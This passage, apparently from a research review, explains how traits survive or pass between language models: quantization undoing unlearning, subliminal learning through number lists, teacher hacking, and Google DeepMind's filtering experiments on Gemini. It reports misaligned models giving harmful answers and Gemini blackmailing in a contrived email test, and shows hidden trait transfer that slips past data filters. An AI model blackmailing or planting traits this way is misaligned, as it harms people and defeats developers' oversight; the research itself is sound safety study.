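Rounding explains the difference. Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest point on a grid, and the spacing of the grid is

Δ = (largest absolute weight) / 2^(N−1)

where N is the number of bits. In the example that Zhang and colleagues use, the largest weight is 200, so the grid points are 25 apart at four bits and about 1.56 apart at eight. Suppose that unlearning has moved one weight from 3 to 5. At four bits both values round to 0, and the quantized model has the same weight as if the unlearning had never happened. At eight bits 3 becomes 3.1 and 5 becomes 4.7, so most of the correction remains. A correction survives rounding only where it carries a weight past the midpoint between two grid points.

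The changes made by unlearning are usually too small to cross the boundaries. Developers keep them small to protect the model's other abilities, typically using a learning rate of 0.00001 or less, while ordinary training of comparable models uses rates ten to thirty times as high. *QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) compared weights before and after unlearning and likewise found that typical changes were too small.

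In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the original model scored 63.9 on questions about the news articles, and 54.4 after four-bit quantization. One unlearning method lowered the full-precision score to 27.1, but quantization raised it again to 50.9, close to the quantized original. A control model trained without the articles scored 33.1 at full precision, since a model can answer some of the questions without having read them. Four-bit quantization raised its score only to 36.0, because it had no knowledge of the articles to recover.

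Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) later reported the same problem in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*. They found that average retained knowledge of the news articles rose from about 13 per cent before four-bit quantization to 54 per cent after it. To make the forgetting withstand quantization, they simulated the rounding during unlearning and changed only the layers that mattered most for forgetting. With one unlearning method, this lowered the quantized model's score on the unwanted articles from 50.1 to 28.3. Its score on the articles it was meant to keep also fell, from 47.7 to 32.8, although the ordinary unlearned model had scored only slightly higher, at 34.2, before quantization.

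With a different method, *KUDA* (2026), the forgetting largely survived quantization to both eight and four bits, though the model lost some general ability at four. Whether quantization undoes a correction therefore depends on how the developer made it.

### Whether flaws outlast safeguards

The experiments seem to show that flaws last longer than safeguards, but the comparison is uneven. Fine-tuning left cognitive biases and many adversarial weaknesses in place, while unrelated changes to the model undermined refusals and unlearning. The flaws mostly came from pretraining, which shapes the whole model, whereas the safeguards came from short training at the end that changed the weights only a little. None of these experiments used equal amounts of training to give one model a flaw and a safeguard, then fine-tuned it to see which disappeared first.

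In several cases, the loss of a safeguard and the survival of a flaw are the same event. A chat model that stops refusing harmful requests goes back to answering them, as it could before its safety training. A model that was trained to forget a novel but can reproduce it after quantization has lost the unlearning and kept the original memorization. Citing these cases as evidence both that safeguards are fragile and that flaws are durable would count them twice.

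Quantization barely affected the model that had never seen the news articles, which was safe from the start and had no late correction to lose. This suggests that the order and extent of training better explain what survives. By the same reasoning, a model should lose a flaw picked up from a small amount of late training as easily as it loses a late safeguard. The two Electra pairs suggest that flaws from pretraining are not permanent either.

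Whether a flaw or safeguard survives depends on what the new training changes and, as the quantization results show, on how large a disturbance the trait can absorb. A refusal that depends on a few sensitive directions may disappear after training on harmless text, and a correction smaller than the rounding step may disappear without any training. If the retraining in the earlier example had changed Alder's weights only slightly, a customer who compressed the June download to four bits could find that the model agreed with wrong doses again.

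For now, this makes flaws more likely to survive than safeguards, because developers usually pretrain first and correct afterwards. It also makes a safety test on the source model a poor guide to a descendant that someone has since fine-tuned or compressed. The descendant's owner has to repeat the test, and can sometimes repair the damage with little data, as with the ten examples that restored refusals.

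## Whether traits can pass through unrelated training data

Cloud and colleagues found that a student model may acquire a teacher's trait from training data that have no apparent connection with the trait, an effect they named subliminal learning. Even if a developer trains the student only on the teacher's arithmetic, for example, the student may still pick up the teacher's bias in medical advice. Cloud and colleagues released the work in July 2025 and published it in *Nature* in April 2026. During 2026 other researchers disputed when the effect occurs, how large it is, and whether teacher and student have to start from the same model.

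### Teachers that love owls and teachers that do harm

In their main experiment, Cloud and colleagues turned a chat model into a teacher by adding a system prompt that told it to love owls. They asked the teacher to continue short lists of numbers and discarded every answer that did not fit a strict format, so that only numbers remained. They then fine-tuned the original model, without the owl prompt, on those lists and asked this student about its favourite animal in many wordings.

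Nature Asia's press release on the study, *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), reports that students of GPT-4.1 teachers named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for a student whose teacher had no favourite. Both groups trained on lists of numbers, so the gap comes from the teacher's preference rather than the use of numbers as training data.

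A fondness for owls is harmless, and it is useful mainly because researchers can measure it easily. Cloud and colleagues also used a teacher that had learned to write insecure code and had become misaligned, meaning here that it gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the teacher's lists, but the student trained on the filtered lists still gave harmful answers. The headline of Hughes's news report on the study, *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, comes from a misaligned answer.

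In another version, the misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning on math problems. The researchers kept only correct solutions whose reasoning looked harmless, but the student still became misaligned. Students trained on the reasoning of well-behaved teachers did not. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards, as the experiments on refusals showed, but the format of the training cannot explain the misalignment here because both groups of students had the same kind of training. Preferences also passed through computer code.

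To check whether the filters had missed some clue to the trait, Cloud and colleagues asked language models to classify the data, put examples into a model's prompt to see whether it could pick out the trait, and read many examples themselves. None of these methods reliably found a clue. On its own, this is weak evidence that there was none, since a clue may be too faint for all three methods to detect.

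Changing the student model gave a better test of whether the numbers had a meaning that any capable model could read. If they did, any capable student should have acquired the trait. Number lists from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano passed the trait to a student based on the same model, but not to one based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Most pairs of different GPT models failed too. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which passed preferences to each other. The researchers think this is probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. A customer who saw only the product names would have had no reason to expect the transfer.

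The same effect occurred in a small image classifier, with no language involved. In the experiment by Hinton and colleagues described earlier, a student learned to recognize 3s after seeing only other digits. Cloud and colleagues trained a student without any handwritten digits or any of the teacher's scores for the ten digits. The student still learned to classify digits by training on the teacher's other outputs.

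### Why the same starting weights help

Cloud and colleagues proved that if a teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the inputs are. The main argument is short if the student learns by reducing squared error.

Let θ₀ be the shared weights and f(θ) the outputs of a model with weights θ on the training inputs. The Jacobian J is a table of how fast each output changes as each weight changes, measured at θ₀. The teacher has the weights θ₀ + d, where d is the small update that gave it the trait. Its outputs then differ from the student's by approximately

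f(θ₀ + d) − f(θ₀) ≈ Jd

The student reduces half the squared length of this gap. The gradient at θ₀ is −JᵀJd, so with a learning rate of η the student's first step is

s = η JᵀJd

To see whether this step goes the teacher's way, multiply it by d:

d · s = η dᵀJᵀJd = η‖Jd‖²

The product is a squared length, so it is never negative. Choosing different training inputs changes J but cannot make the product negative, which is why lists of numbers can pass on a trait as well as text about owls can.

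Take a model with two weights and one output, with J = (1, 0.5). The output rises by 1 for each unit of the first weight and by 0.5 for each unit of the second. Suppose the teacher's update changed only the second weight, so d = (0, 1) and the teacher's output rises by Jd = 0.5. The student's step is proportional to

JᵀJd = (0.5, 0.25)

Its product with d is 0.25, which is 0.5 squared and so matches the formula. With a learning rate of 0.1, the student moves by (0.05, 0.025). Its second weight moves towards the teacher's, but its first weight, which did not change in the teacher, moves twice as far.

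If the student keeps training on this one input, it stops at (0.4, 0.2), where its output matches the teacher's exactly. By then it has made only a fifth of the teacher's change to the second weight. More varied data would bring it closer to the teacher's full change. On another input with J = (1, −0.5), the teacher's output falls by 0.5, and the only change that fits both inputs is the teacher's own, (0, 1). A student can therefore learn the teacher's whole update from data on an unrelated subject, provided that the data vary enough.

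The result concerns weights, and extending it to behaviour requires a further argument. Suppose the teacher acquired its trait by a gradient step on some objective, such as naming owls more often. Then d points in the direction that improves the objective fastest, and any small step with a positive dot product with d also improves it, so the student will name owls more often too. This guarantee does not cover traits that the teacher picked up as side effects. For example, if the strength of a side effect equals the second weight minus the first, the teacher's update raises it by 1, while the student that stopped at (0.4, 0.2) has lowered it by 0.2.

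The theorem assumes that the teacher's update and the student's step are both small, and the calculation above also assumes that the student is trained on the teacher's full outputs. The theorem gives no minimum size for the effect. If the teacher's update doesn't change the training outputs at all, Jd is zero and the student's parameters don't change. The theorem also doesn't show that a trait will survive thousands of further training steps.

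A student with different starting weights has its own Jacobian, J′, and its step is proportional to J′ᵀJd (ignoring any gap between the two models' outputs before the teacher's update). If J′ = (1, −0.5), the step is proportional to (0.5, −0.25), which moves the second weight away from the teacher's. The guarantee therefore no longer holds, but this does not prove that transfer between different models is impossible.

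### From a system prompt to a list of numbers

The owl teacher does not quite fit the theorem, because a system prompt leaves a model's weights unchanged and d is therefore zero. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to account for this case. While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can change the model's behaviour by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to these activations. Blank and colleagues recorded a model's activations with a prompt to love cats and with a neutral prompt, and used the average difference as the steering vector for loving cats.

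This vector accounted for most of the transfer. Students acquired almost none of the preference when the researchers removed the vector from the teacher's activations but kept the cat prompt, and they did acquire it when the researchers dropped the prompt and added the vector. Fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers had shifted the students' activations in a similar direction, and undoing the shift along that direction removed more than half of the trait. A prompt therefore acts roughly like a small constant addition to the model, and a student can learn that addition much as it could learn a change in weights.

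The same idea helps explain why some preferences never transfer. Across 16 animals, student models largely learned to prefer the ones that a steering vector could make Qwen2.5 prefer, with a rank correlation of 0.75. The vector had no effect on the model's answers for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, and students did not learn to prefer those animals either.

Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, redid the theorem's calculation for this setting, with d as the teacher's steering vector and J as the response of the model's scores to it. Because a language model's outputs are probabilities, the student's first step becomes proportional to

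JᵀΛJd

where Λ is a matrix that depends on the probabilities the model already gives to each token. The product with d still cannot be negative. As in the two-weight example, the first step points well away from d, because it favours whatever affects the numbers most.

Repeated training steps corrected this when the student was trained on the teacher's full probabilities. After 10,000 steps on 500 lists of numbers, a Qwen student had recovered 99 per cent of the teacher's vector in the directions that affect the numbers most and 77 per cent in those that affect them least. Students trained only on the numbers recovered much less, even with tens of thousands of lists. Each number is a single draw from the teacher's probabilities, so it includes random error, and the many steps needed to recover the directions with weaker effects also magnify the error in them. More lists reduce this error,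 but further training on the same lists does not. New lists generated from old prompts helped as much as lists from new prompts.

### Whether the effect depends on adapters

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief and colleagues linked the effect in open-weight models to LoRA adapters. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 lists per teacher at many adapter ranks, with a fixed learning rate of 0.0002. They asked each student 50 questions, 100 times each, and counted the answers that contained the animal's name.

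For most animals, the effect rose with rank and then fell. The untrained model named cats in 9.5 per cent of its answers, compared with 39.0 per cent for a student of the cat teacher at rank 8 and only 1.4 per cent at rank 128. For eagles, the figure rose from 4.7 per cent in the untrained model to 22.8 per cent at rank 8 and 71.9 per cent at rank 128, then fell to 6.5 per cent at rank 512. The effect disappeared under full fine-tuning.

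The effect also depended heavily on the system prompt. A rank-32 student of the wolf teacher named wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers with the system prompt used in its training, and in 12.9 per cent with no system prompt. The untrained model named wolves in 8.9 per cent. Students of the cat and eagle teachers regained most of the effect when the researchers switched the adapter on only at the word "Qwen" in the default prompt, so the word apparently served as a trigger for the trait.

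Blank and colleagues likewise found no transfer under full fine-tuning in Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 or OLMo 3. They also reported that transfer needed an adaptive optimizer, a training method such as Adam that scales each weight's step according to the size of its recent gradients. Plain gradient descent uses one learning rate for every weight, and in their runs a few weights with very large gradients swamped the faint signal from the teacher. However, Cloud and colleagues found that small networks acquired a trait after a single step of plain gradient descent.

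In *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, a post describing preliminary work, Feng (2026) repeated the experiment on the same Qwen model with different learning rates and amounts of data. With 10,000 lists and a learning rate of 0.0002, transfer again rose and then fell as rank increased. When Feng chose the best learning rate for each rank, low ranks transferred the trait well, but rank 256 and full fine-tuning still did not. With 250,000 lists, the trait transferred at every rank tested, and full fine-tuning came close to the same level as the data grew towards a million lists. Feng excluded students that had stopped writing coherent English, so damaged models do not explain the result.

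Repeating the old lists worked less well than adding new ones. At high ranks, training on 10,000 lists forty times had less effect than training on 25,800 lists twice, although the student processed about eight times as many examples. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' account, because repeating a list repeats its random errors. Feng suggests instead that the signal lies at rare points where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers, and that each new list supplies a few more of these points. Both explanations predict that new lists will work better than repeated ones, but Feng acknowledges that the second does not explain why low ranks need so much less data.

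Two details of the methods may have made the difference between adapters and full fine-tuning look sharper than it is. First, Feng found that the lists Blank and colleagues had released all came from the same random seed, so the first number in each answer varied about as much as a fair draw from 100 numbers, compared with nearly 800 in fresh data. Second, counting words can miss a preference that is already growing, because the usual sampling settings exclude any word whose probability is below a cutoff. In one full fine-tuning run, the probability that the model gave to "cat" rose steadily from the start, while the share of its answers that named cats stayed near zero for a thousand steps.

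A failure to find subliminal learning in one study is also weak evidence that the model is incapable of it. Nief and colleagues saw none in Llama 3.1, but Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, trained the same model with LoRA on 30,000 lists per teacher, using settings tuned to each model and type of teacher. Students of prompted teachers named their teacher's favourite almost 100 per cent of the time.

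"Artifact" is therefore too strong a word. LoRA makes the effect much easier to produce with 10,000 examples, but it isn't required. Nief and colleagues' warning about fragility holds up better, since nobody has shown that a larger dataset makes the trait independent of the system prompt. Full fine-tuning probably lowers the risk for someone training a Qwen model on a few thousand machine-written examples, but someone distilling on a million examples has less reason to rely on it.

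### Whether teacher and student need the same base

Hadley and Gultepe believe that a shared starting point is essential. They think a preference is linked to particular numbers mostly by accidents of the model's weights, so only a student with the same accidents can pick up the preference from the numbers. They tested this by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the noisy copy as both teacher and student. If the link had come from real knowledge, such as an association between cats and the number nine because cats have nine lives, noise should have weakened it. Instead, the change in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as large in Llama 3.1. This supports the idea that accidental links help, but it does not show that they are the only kind, because every student in the experiment shared its teacher's weights.

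Tang, Anand and Paulo tested the claim directly in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026) and reached the opposite conclusion. They used Pythia and OLMo, two model families that come in several closely matched versions. Some versions started from the same random weights but were trained on different text, or on the same text in a different order. Others started from different random weights. (Two published Pythia versions that were supposed to have different starting weights turned out to have the same ones, so the researchers retrained their own.) They fine-tuned each teacher to prefer an animal, then had it generate lists of numbers to train students of every kind.

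Their study differs from those on Qwen in almost every respect:

| | Nief and colleagues | Feng | Tang and colleagues, number lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Mainly Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B, trained for chat | Mainly Qwen2.5-7B, trained for chat | Pythia-160M and 410M and OLMo-1B, without chat training |
| Source of the teacher's trait | System prompt | System prompt | Fine-tuning |
| Student's training | LoRA and full fine-tuning, one learning rate | LoRA and full fine-tuning, tuned learning rates | Many combinations of settings |
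| Measure of the trait | Share of answers that name the animal | Share of answers or stories that name the animal | Probability of the animal as the next word, compared with a control student |
| Main result with a shared base | Strong at some adapter ranks, absent under full fine-tuning | Present at every rank and under full fine-tuning, given enough data | Strong in both families |

Tang and colleagues counted how many students gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than every control student did. For those students alone, they then measured the gain over the matching control:

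| Teacher and student | Students above every control (%) | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same random start, different data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different random start, same data order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19 | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86 | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same random start, different text | 37 | 2.1 |
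| OLMo, different random start, same text | 48 | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37 | 2.5 |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18 | 1.9 |
| Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B | 14 | 2.5 |

Even the small effects appeared more often than chance would explain. Among Pythia pairs that differed in both random start and data order, 5,010 students beat every control. When the researchers randomly shuffled the labels of students and controls, the count exceeded 586 only one time in twenty. But the gains in the table cover only students that beat the controls, so they overstate what an average student acquired. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models also tended to come after long training that had made the student worse at predicting ordinary text. OLMo students got hardly any worse at this.

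Much of the apparent contradiction with the theorem comes from two uses of the word "initialization". The theorem requires teacher and student to have the same weights just before the teacher acquires its trait. In Tang and colleagues' comparisons, a shared initialization means the same random weights before pretraining, and two models can diverge widely after that. Only the same-model pairs meet the theorem's condition, and they show by far the strongest transfer in both families. The study is consistent with the theorem but contradicts the broader claim that subliminal learning occurs only when teacher and student share a base.

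Differences in the size of the experiments can explain the earlier failures. Cloud and colleagues did as few as five runs for each pair of different base models. Five runs are enough to detect a jump from 12 to 60 per cent, but not a typical gain of one or two percentage points, which Tang and colleagues needed thousands of runs to establish.

The signal may also differ between models. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a teacher's lists, then built artificial lists by drawing every number at random at those frequencies. The artificial lists kept between 40 and 92 per cent of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo. When Cloud and colleagues shuffled a teacher's numbers across all its answers, which also preserves how common each number is, the transfer to GPT-4.1 nano fell sharply. A preference for certain numbers might pass between unrelated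 models more easily than a pattern in their order, especially if both models had learned the same associations from similar text. Nobody has yet tested whether this explains the transfer between different base models.

Tang and colleagues also gave students the teacher's full probabilities on text that the students had written themselves. The preference passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and same-model pairs had no consistent advantage in the smaller comparisons. However, the training data were not entirely unrelated to the preference. Although the text contained no animals, the teacher's ten likeliest next words included words related to its favourite animal more than a hundred times as often as the original model's did. When the researchers used the teacher's ten likeliest words and left animal names out of the training, the transfer shrank greatly, and almost none remained from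 Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M. It is also unclear how unrelated the data are when traits pass through ordinary prose, as political sympathies did between model families in *Subliminal Learning Across Models*.

Tang and colleagues also transferred a trait using full fine-tuning and plain gradient descent, with a much higher learning rate than Adam needs. At least for a small model, this contradicts Blank and colleagues' view that adaptive optimizers are necessary. Tang and colleagues report this result only for Pythia-160M, so their paper does not show that a trait can pass when the shared base, the adapter and the adaptive optimizer are all absent.

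The point in training at which a model is copied can also matter. Tang and colleagues took teachers and students from different points in Pythia's pretraining and found that models develop the ability to pass on a preference separately from the ability to acquire one. Numbers generated by a teacher based on the 85,000-step checkpoint affected later checkpoints more than the 85,000-step checkpoint itself. A model that seems not to acquire traits from its own teacher may therefore still acquire them from another, or pass them on.

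### When the student acquires a neighbouring trait

Most of these experiments ask whether the student acquired the teacher's exact preference. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured what happened to other preferences at the same time. They gave teachers one of 30 favourite colours, for example, and trained a student on each teacher's unrelated outputs, such as numbers, random tokens or code. For every pair of a teacher's trait z and a possible answer z′, they calculated

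SL(z, z′) = average of log [ probability of z′ after training / probability of z′ before training ]

over ten questions such as "What's your favorite color?" A score of 0.69 means that the probability of the answer has roughly doubled.

A teacher that preferred emerald could raise the probability of "green" by a larger factor than that of "emerald". In 678 of 900 cases, covering several models and kinds of trait, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own trait. The teacher's trait came first in the remaining 25 per cent. Each case had 30 possible answers, so chance would put the teacher's trait first in only about 3 per cent of cases, roughly a seventh of the observed rate.

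In all 30 experimental conditions, traits also gained more from teachers with similar traits than from other teachers. Similar traits included colours of a similar hue, cities in the same region and related animals. Early in training, the student's preferences shifted towards a whole group of similar traits, and the teacher's own trait became more distinct later. The teacher and student always came from the same checkpoint, so the study does not show whether the pattern holds between different models.

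Zhao and Zhong found that traits which shifted the teacher's numbers in similar ways also tended to transfer to each other, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.72 on Qwen2.5. This grouping of traits is hard to reconcile with Hadley and Gultepe's claim that a prompt about tigers and a prompt about lions need not produce similar numbers. The theorem's algebra suggests how similar traits can produce similar numbers even if the link between trait and numbers is accidental. If two teachers' updates d are close, their effects on the output, Jd, are close as well, even if J looks random. This approximation can break down for large changes to a deep network, so Hadley and Gultepe could still be right.

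It is hard for a developer checking a student model to know which question to ask. Nief and colleagues noticed that students of a teacher that preferred wolves often named the wolverine as their favourite animal, and that some students of teachers that preferred dragonflies preferred bees. A test that counted only wolves and dragonflies would have recorded those answers as no transfer.

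## Which habits students take from teachers, and whether filtering stops them

Researchers gave the teachers in those experiments their preferences, and the teachers mostly wrote lists of numbers. A student trained on an ordinary model's answers to ordinary questions is exposed to many more of its teacher's habits, including some its developer has not noticed or does not want. In several recent experiments, deleting the answers that showed a bad habit before training on the rest made almost no difference to whether the student picked it up.

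Many inherited habits are harmless. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tried to identify a student's teacher from the student's writing. Shared words and phrases did not identify the teacher reliably, but students tended to use the same grammatical patterns as their teachers, such as a particular sequence of adjectives, nouns and verbs.

### What image classifiers took from their teachers

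*What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (Ojha, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared image classifiers that had learned partly from a teacher's outputs with independent classifiers of the same design that had no teacher. In one experiment, the teacher had been trained on pictures with altered brightness and colour, and it gave the same answer before and after such a change 92.5 per cent of the time. The independent student did so 71.3 per cent of the time and the distilled student 82.1 per cent, although neither had seen an altered picture in training. Students of a teacher trained without these alterations scored considerably lower than the distilled student, so the improvement came from what this particular teacher had learned.

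Distilled students also inherited some of the teacher's weaknesses. Pictures that the researchers had altered until they fooled the teacher also fooled the distilled students between 48 and 52 per cent of the time, compared with 44.2 per cent for the independent student. In a similar pair of models, pictures made to fool an unrelated network fooled both kinds of student about equally often, which suggests that distillation had passed on the teacher's particular weaknesses rather than making the student easier to fool in general. The effect disappeared when teacher and student had very different designs.

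Ojha and colleagues also trained a teacher to classify faces by gender, and it was accurate overall but did relatively badly on one racial group. A student trained without the teacher, on faces chosen to avoid this problem, did about equally well on every group. When the same kind of student learned from the same faces with the teacher's help, its accuracy rose overall but rose less for the group on which the teacher did badly. The student therefore became less fair, which a developer who looked only at average accuracy would have missed.

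A small linear classifier shows why the teacher's outputs carry so much. Suppose that a teacher answers "yes" when the score

x₁ + 3x₂ − 2

is positive. On the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) its scores are −2, −1 and 1, so its answers are no, no and yes. A student that learns only from these answers could satisfy them in many ways, for example with the score x₂ − 0.5. A student that has to match the scores themselves has three equations for its two weights and its constant:

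b = −2,  w₁ + b = −1,  w₂ + b = 1

The only solution is the teacher's rule, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 3. On a new input, (3, 0), the independent student answers no, while the distilled student answers yes, as the teacher does, whether or not yes is correct.

Large student networks become more like their teachers, though they do not recover them exactly. Ojha and colleagues distilled a student classifier using only grey digits, then compared its decision boundaries with the teacher's on coloured digits, which the student had never seen. The similarity was 0.67, compared with 0.42 for an independent student, and the distilled student also read coloured digits better. This explanation requires the teacher's scores, not just its written answers, but unlike the theorem on subliminal learning, it does not require teacher and student to start from the same weights.

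### Teacher hacking

A teacher is itself only an approximation to the right answers. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, asked whether a student can go on improving as an imitator while getting worse at the task. They call this teacher hacking, and define it by two distances that change in opposite directions as training continues:

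distance(student, teacher) falls, while distance(student, truth) rises

Nobody can measure the second distance for an ordinary language task, because the true distribution of good answers is unknown. Tiapkin and colleagues therefore used a model with three billion weights as an oracle and defined its answers as correct. They first trained a smaller teacher and an even smaller student on a limited number of the oracle's answers. They then trained the student on the teacher's probabilities for up to 50 passes through the data. The tasks were summarizing news, translating English into German and following instructions.

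In the news task, the teacher wrote one answer to each of 200,000 prompts, and the student trained on this fixed set repeatedly. At first the student came closer to both the teacher and the oracle. Later it moved away from the oracle while still approaching the teacher. Ordinary overfitting does not explain this, because the student kept getting closer to the teacher even on prompts it had not trained on.

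The problem did not occur when the teacher or the student wrote fresh answers for every pass. When the set of answers was fixed, using more varied prompts helped. With the same total number of answers, students did worse when the answers covered half as many prompts, and worse still when they covered a fifth as many. Training for only one to three passes also avoided the harm. Developers without an oracle can use the student's distance from the teacher as a warning sign. In healthy training, this distance falls along a straight line on a logarithmic plot, and it left that line when hacking began.

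Fresh and varied answers prevent the additional loss of quality that comes from fitting one sample of the teacher's answers too closely, but the student still learns the teacher's errors. The experiments used teachers and students of at most 800 million weights and gave students the teacher's full probabilities, so the safe number of passes may differ for a large chatbot trained on text alone.

### Three habits of Gemini

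After supervised fine-tuning, commercial chatbots usually go through reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. Google DeepMind compared the finished Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions whose training had stopped after supervised fine-tuning. The finished models behaved much like the earlier versions on tests of refusals, cheating at programming tasks and other safety-relevant behaviour. The team concluded that most of this behaviour in Gemini seems to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, but cautioned that this may not hold for other model families.

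If so, removing bad examples from the fine-tuning data ought to be an effective way to remove bad behaviour. In June 2026 Google DeepMind reported that such filtering often works surprisingly poorly, and investigated why with three of Gemini's hereditary traits:

- *Date confusion.* The model doubts that the year is really 2026. The team gave it 800 requests to summarize documents dated 2026 and counted the answers, or the reasoning before them, that expressed this doubt.
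- *Blackmail.* In a contrived test adapted from one by Anthropic, the model handles a company's email and comes across an affair that it could use as a threat. The score is the percentage of runs in which it does.
- *Negative emotion.* The team told the model again and again that it was wrong, and another model rated the distress in its replies from 0 to 10.

To find where these traits came from, the team took 10,000 random prompts from the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3, an open model that does not show the traits. It made four training sets from these prompts, each with different answers. One set kept the original answers, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The other three used answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, one model per set. The team then trained a copy of Gemini 3 Flash on each set, starting from the version that had only been pretrained.

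Date confusion and blackmail persisted in the student that learned from Gemini 3.1 Pro and largely disappeared in the one that learned from the Olmo answers. The Kimi and GLM students' scores also rose and fell with their teachers' scores. Since the prompts and the student's starting weights were the same, the teachers' answers must have caused these differences. However, the students showed less date confusion and more blackmail than their teachers.

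Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team replaced Gemini's usual prompts with Olmo's, while changing which model wrote the answers had little effect. The team did not establish whether Gemini's usual prompts leave the right reaction to criticism unclear, or whether some of the answers to them express frustration.

Olmo did not blackmail anyone, but it almost never noticed that it had the opportunity, so this is only weak evidence that it would refrain. This concern applies less to the Gemini student trained on Olmo's answers. That student noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the other students, and when it did, it was the least likely of them to blackmail anyone.

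### Deleting prompts and replacing answers

The next step was to find out which answers mattered. Google DeepMind picked out the prompts to which either the Gemini or the Olmo answer involved role-play (540 of the 10,000) and those to which either answer mentioned a date (734). It then trained students on different combinations of the two sets of answers, and in some runs left the selected prompts out altogether. For blackmail and role-play, the results followed this pattern:

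| Role-play prompts | All other prompts | Did the student show the trait? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Olmo answers | Yes |
| Deleted | Olmo answers | No |
| Olmo answers | Gemini's answers | No |
| Deleted | Gemini's answers | Yes |

Date confusion followed the same pattern with prompts involving dates. In each case, changing the answers for 5 to 8 per cent of the prompts was enough to give a student the trait or prevent it. Deleting those prompts had almost no effect.

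A model with two weights behaves the same way. Let x₁ be 1 for every prompt and x₂ be 1 only for role-play, and let the output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ measure how closely the student's answer resembles Gemini's. Both weights start at 0. If Gemini answers the ordinary prompts and the developer deletes the role-play prompts, the only training input is (1, 0), with a target of 1. Training ends at the weights (1, 0), and the output for a role-play prompt is

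1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 1

The student role-plays like Gemini because it has learned to do everything like Gemini, and no example taught it an exception. If the developer keeps the role-play prompts but replaces their answers, the training data include the input (1, 1) with a target of 0. Training then ends at (1, −1), which gives an output of 0 for role-play, so the student has learned the exception. The same model gives the right result for the other two rows of the table.

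The comparison suggests that when an example is deleted, the student falls back on whatever else it has learned. Deletion should work if the remaining data show the opposite behavior, as in the second row. But a developer who filters one teacher's answers is normally in the situation shown in the last row, where all the remaining data come from that same teacher.

It also explains why such causes are hard to find. Standard methods for tracing a behaviour to its training data estimate the effect of leaving out a few examples. For the last row, they would show that leaving out the role-play prompts has little effect, although changing the answers to those prompts removes the trait.

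Someone still has to work out which prompts to change, and the link between role-play and blackmail is not easy to guess, unlike the one between dates and date confusion. The team thinks that Gemini blackmails people in the test because it readily takes on a role, and that a student which learns this readiness blackmails people too. Role-play was not the only route, since almost every selection of prompts the team tried affected blackmail. In one run, the only Gemini answers it added were to 89 prompts from a safety dataset that at least one of the two sources had refused. These made up less than 1 per cent of the data, but the student blackmailed more often.

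### Which explanations remain

Google DeepMind had started with seven possible reasons for the failure of filtering. Its experiments weakened most of them as explanations of date confusion and blackmail:

| Possible explanation | Status after the experiments |
|---|---|
| Mild examples of the trait get past the filter, and the student generalizes from them | Still possible |
| Subliminal learning passes the trait through unrelated data | Weakened, because teacher and student had different starting weights |
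| The answers bring out a "Gemini" character that the student already knows from pretraining | Weakened in its simplest form, because the three traits behaved differently |
| The student adopts whatever character best fits all the fine-tuning answers, and that character has the trait | Still possible |
| The prompts leave the right behaviour unclear, so the student falls back on its pretraining | Weakened, because other answers to the same prompts removed the trait |
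| Certain prompts produce the trait whatever the answers are | Weakened for the same reason |
| Pretraining has already fixed the trait | Weakened for the same reason |

The choice of teacher made little difference to negative emotion, and the last three explanations are all still possible for that trait. Pretraining may well contribute, since Gemini scored higher than Olmo on negative emotion even after both had trained on the Olmo data.

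Subliminal learning is less likely than the other remaining explanations, but the experiments do not rule it out. Tang and colleagues found small effects between models with different starting weights, as the last section described. Such effects would have to be much larger here to explain the results.

The two explanations the table lists as still possible are hard to tell apart. When the team mixed Gemini and Olmo answers at random, date confusion rose steadily with the share from Gemini. The team took this as mild evidence that students adopt a whole character, since each additional Gemini answer makes the Gemini character fit the data better. But the other explanation would also produce a steady rise, because each additional Gemini answer may contain a faint trace of doubt about dates. Blackmail appeared with fewer Gemini answers, but its results were noisier.

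A more sensitive filter should eventually work if faint traces in the teacher's answers are responsible, but if students adopt a whole character, there may be nothing in any single answer for a filter to find.

### The same tests on open models

Arthur Conmy, working independently, repeated the tests with models that anyone can download. He used 20,000 prompts like those in the Olmo data and trained the students with LoRA adapters. Teacher and student always came from different model families, so subliminal learning is an unlikely explanation. He left out date confusion because none of the possible teachers he checked showed it.

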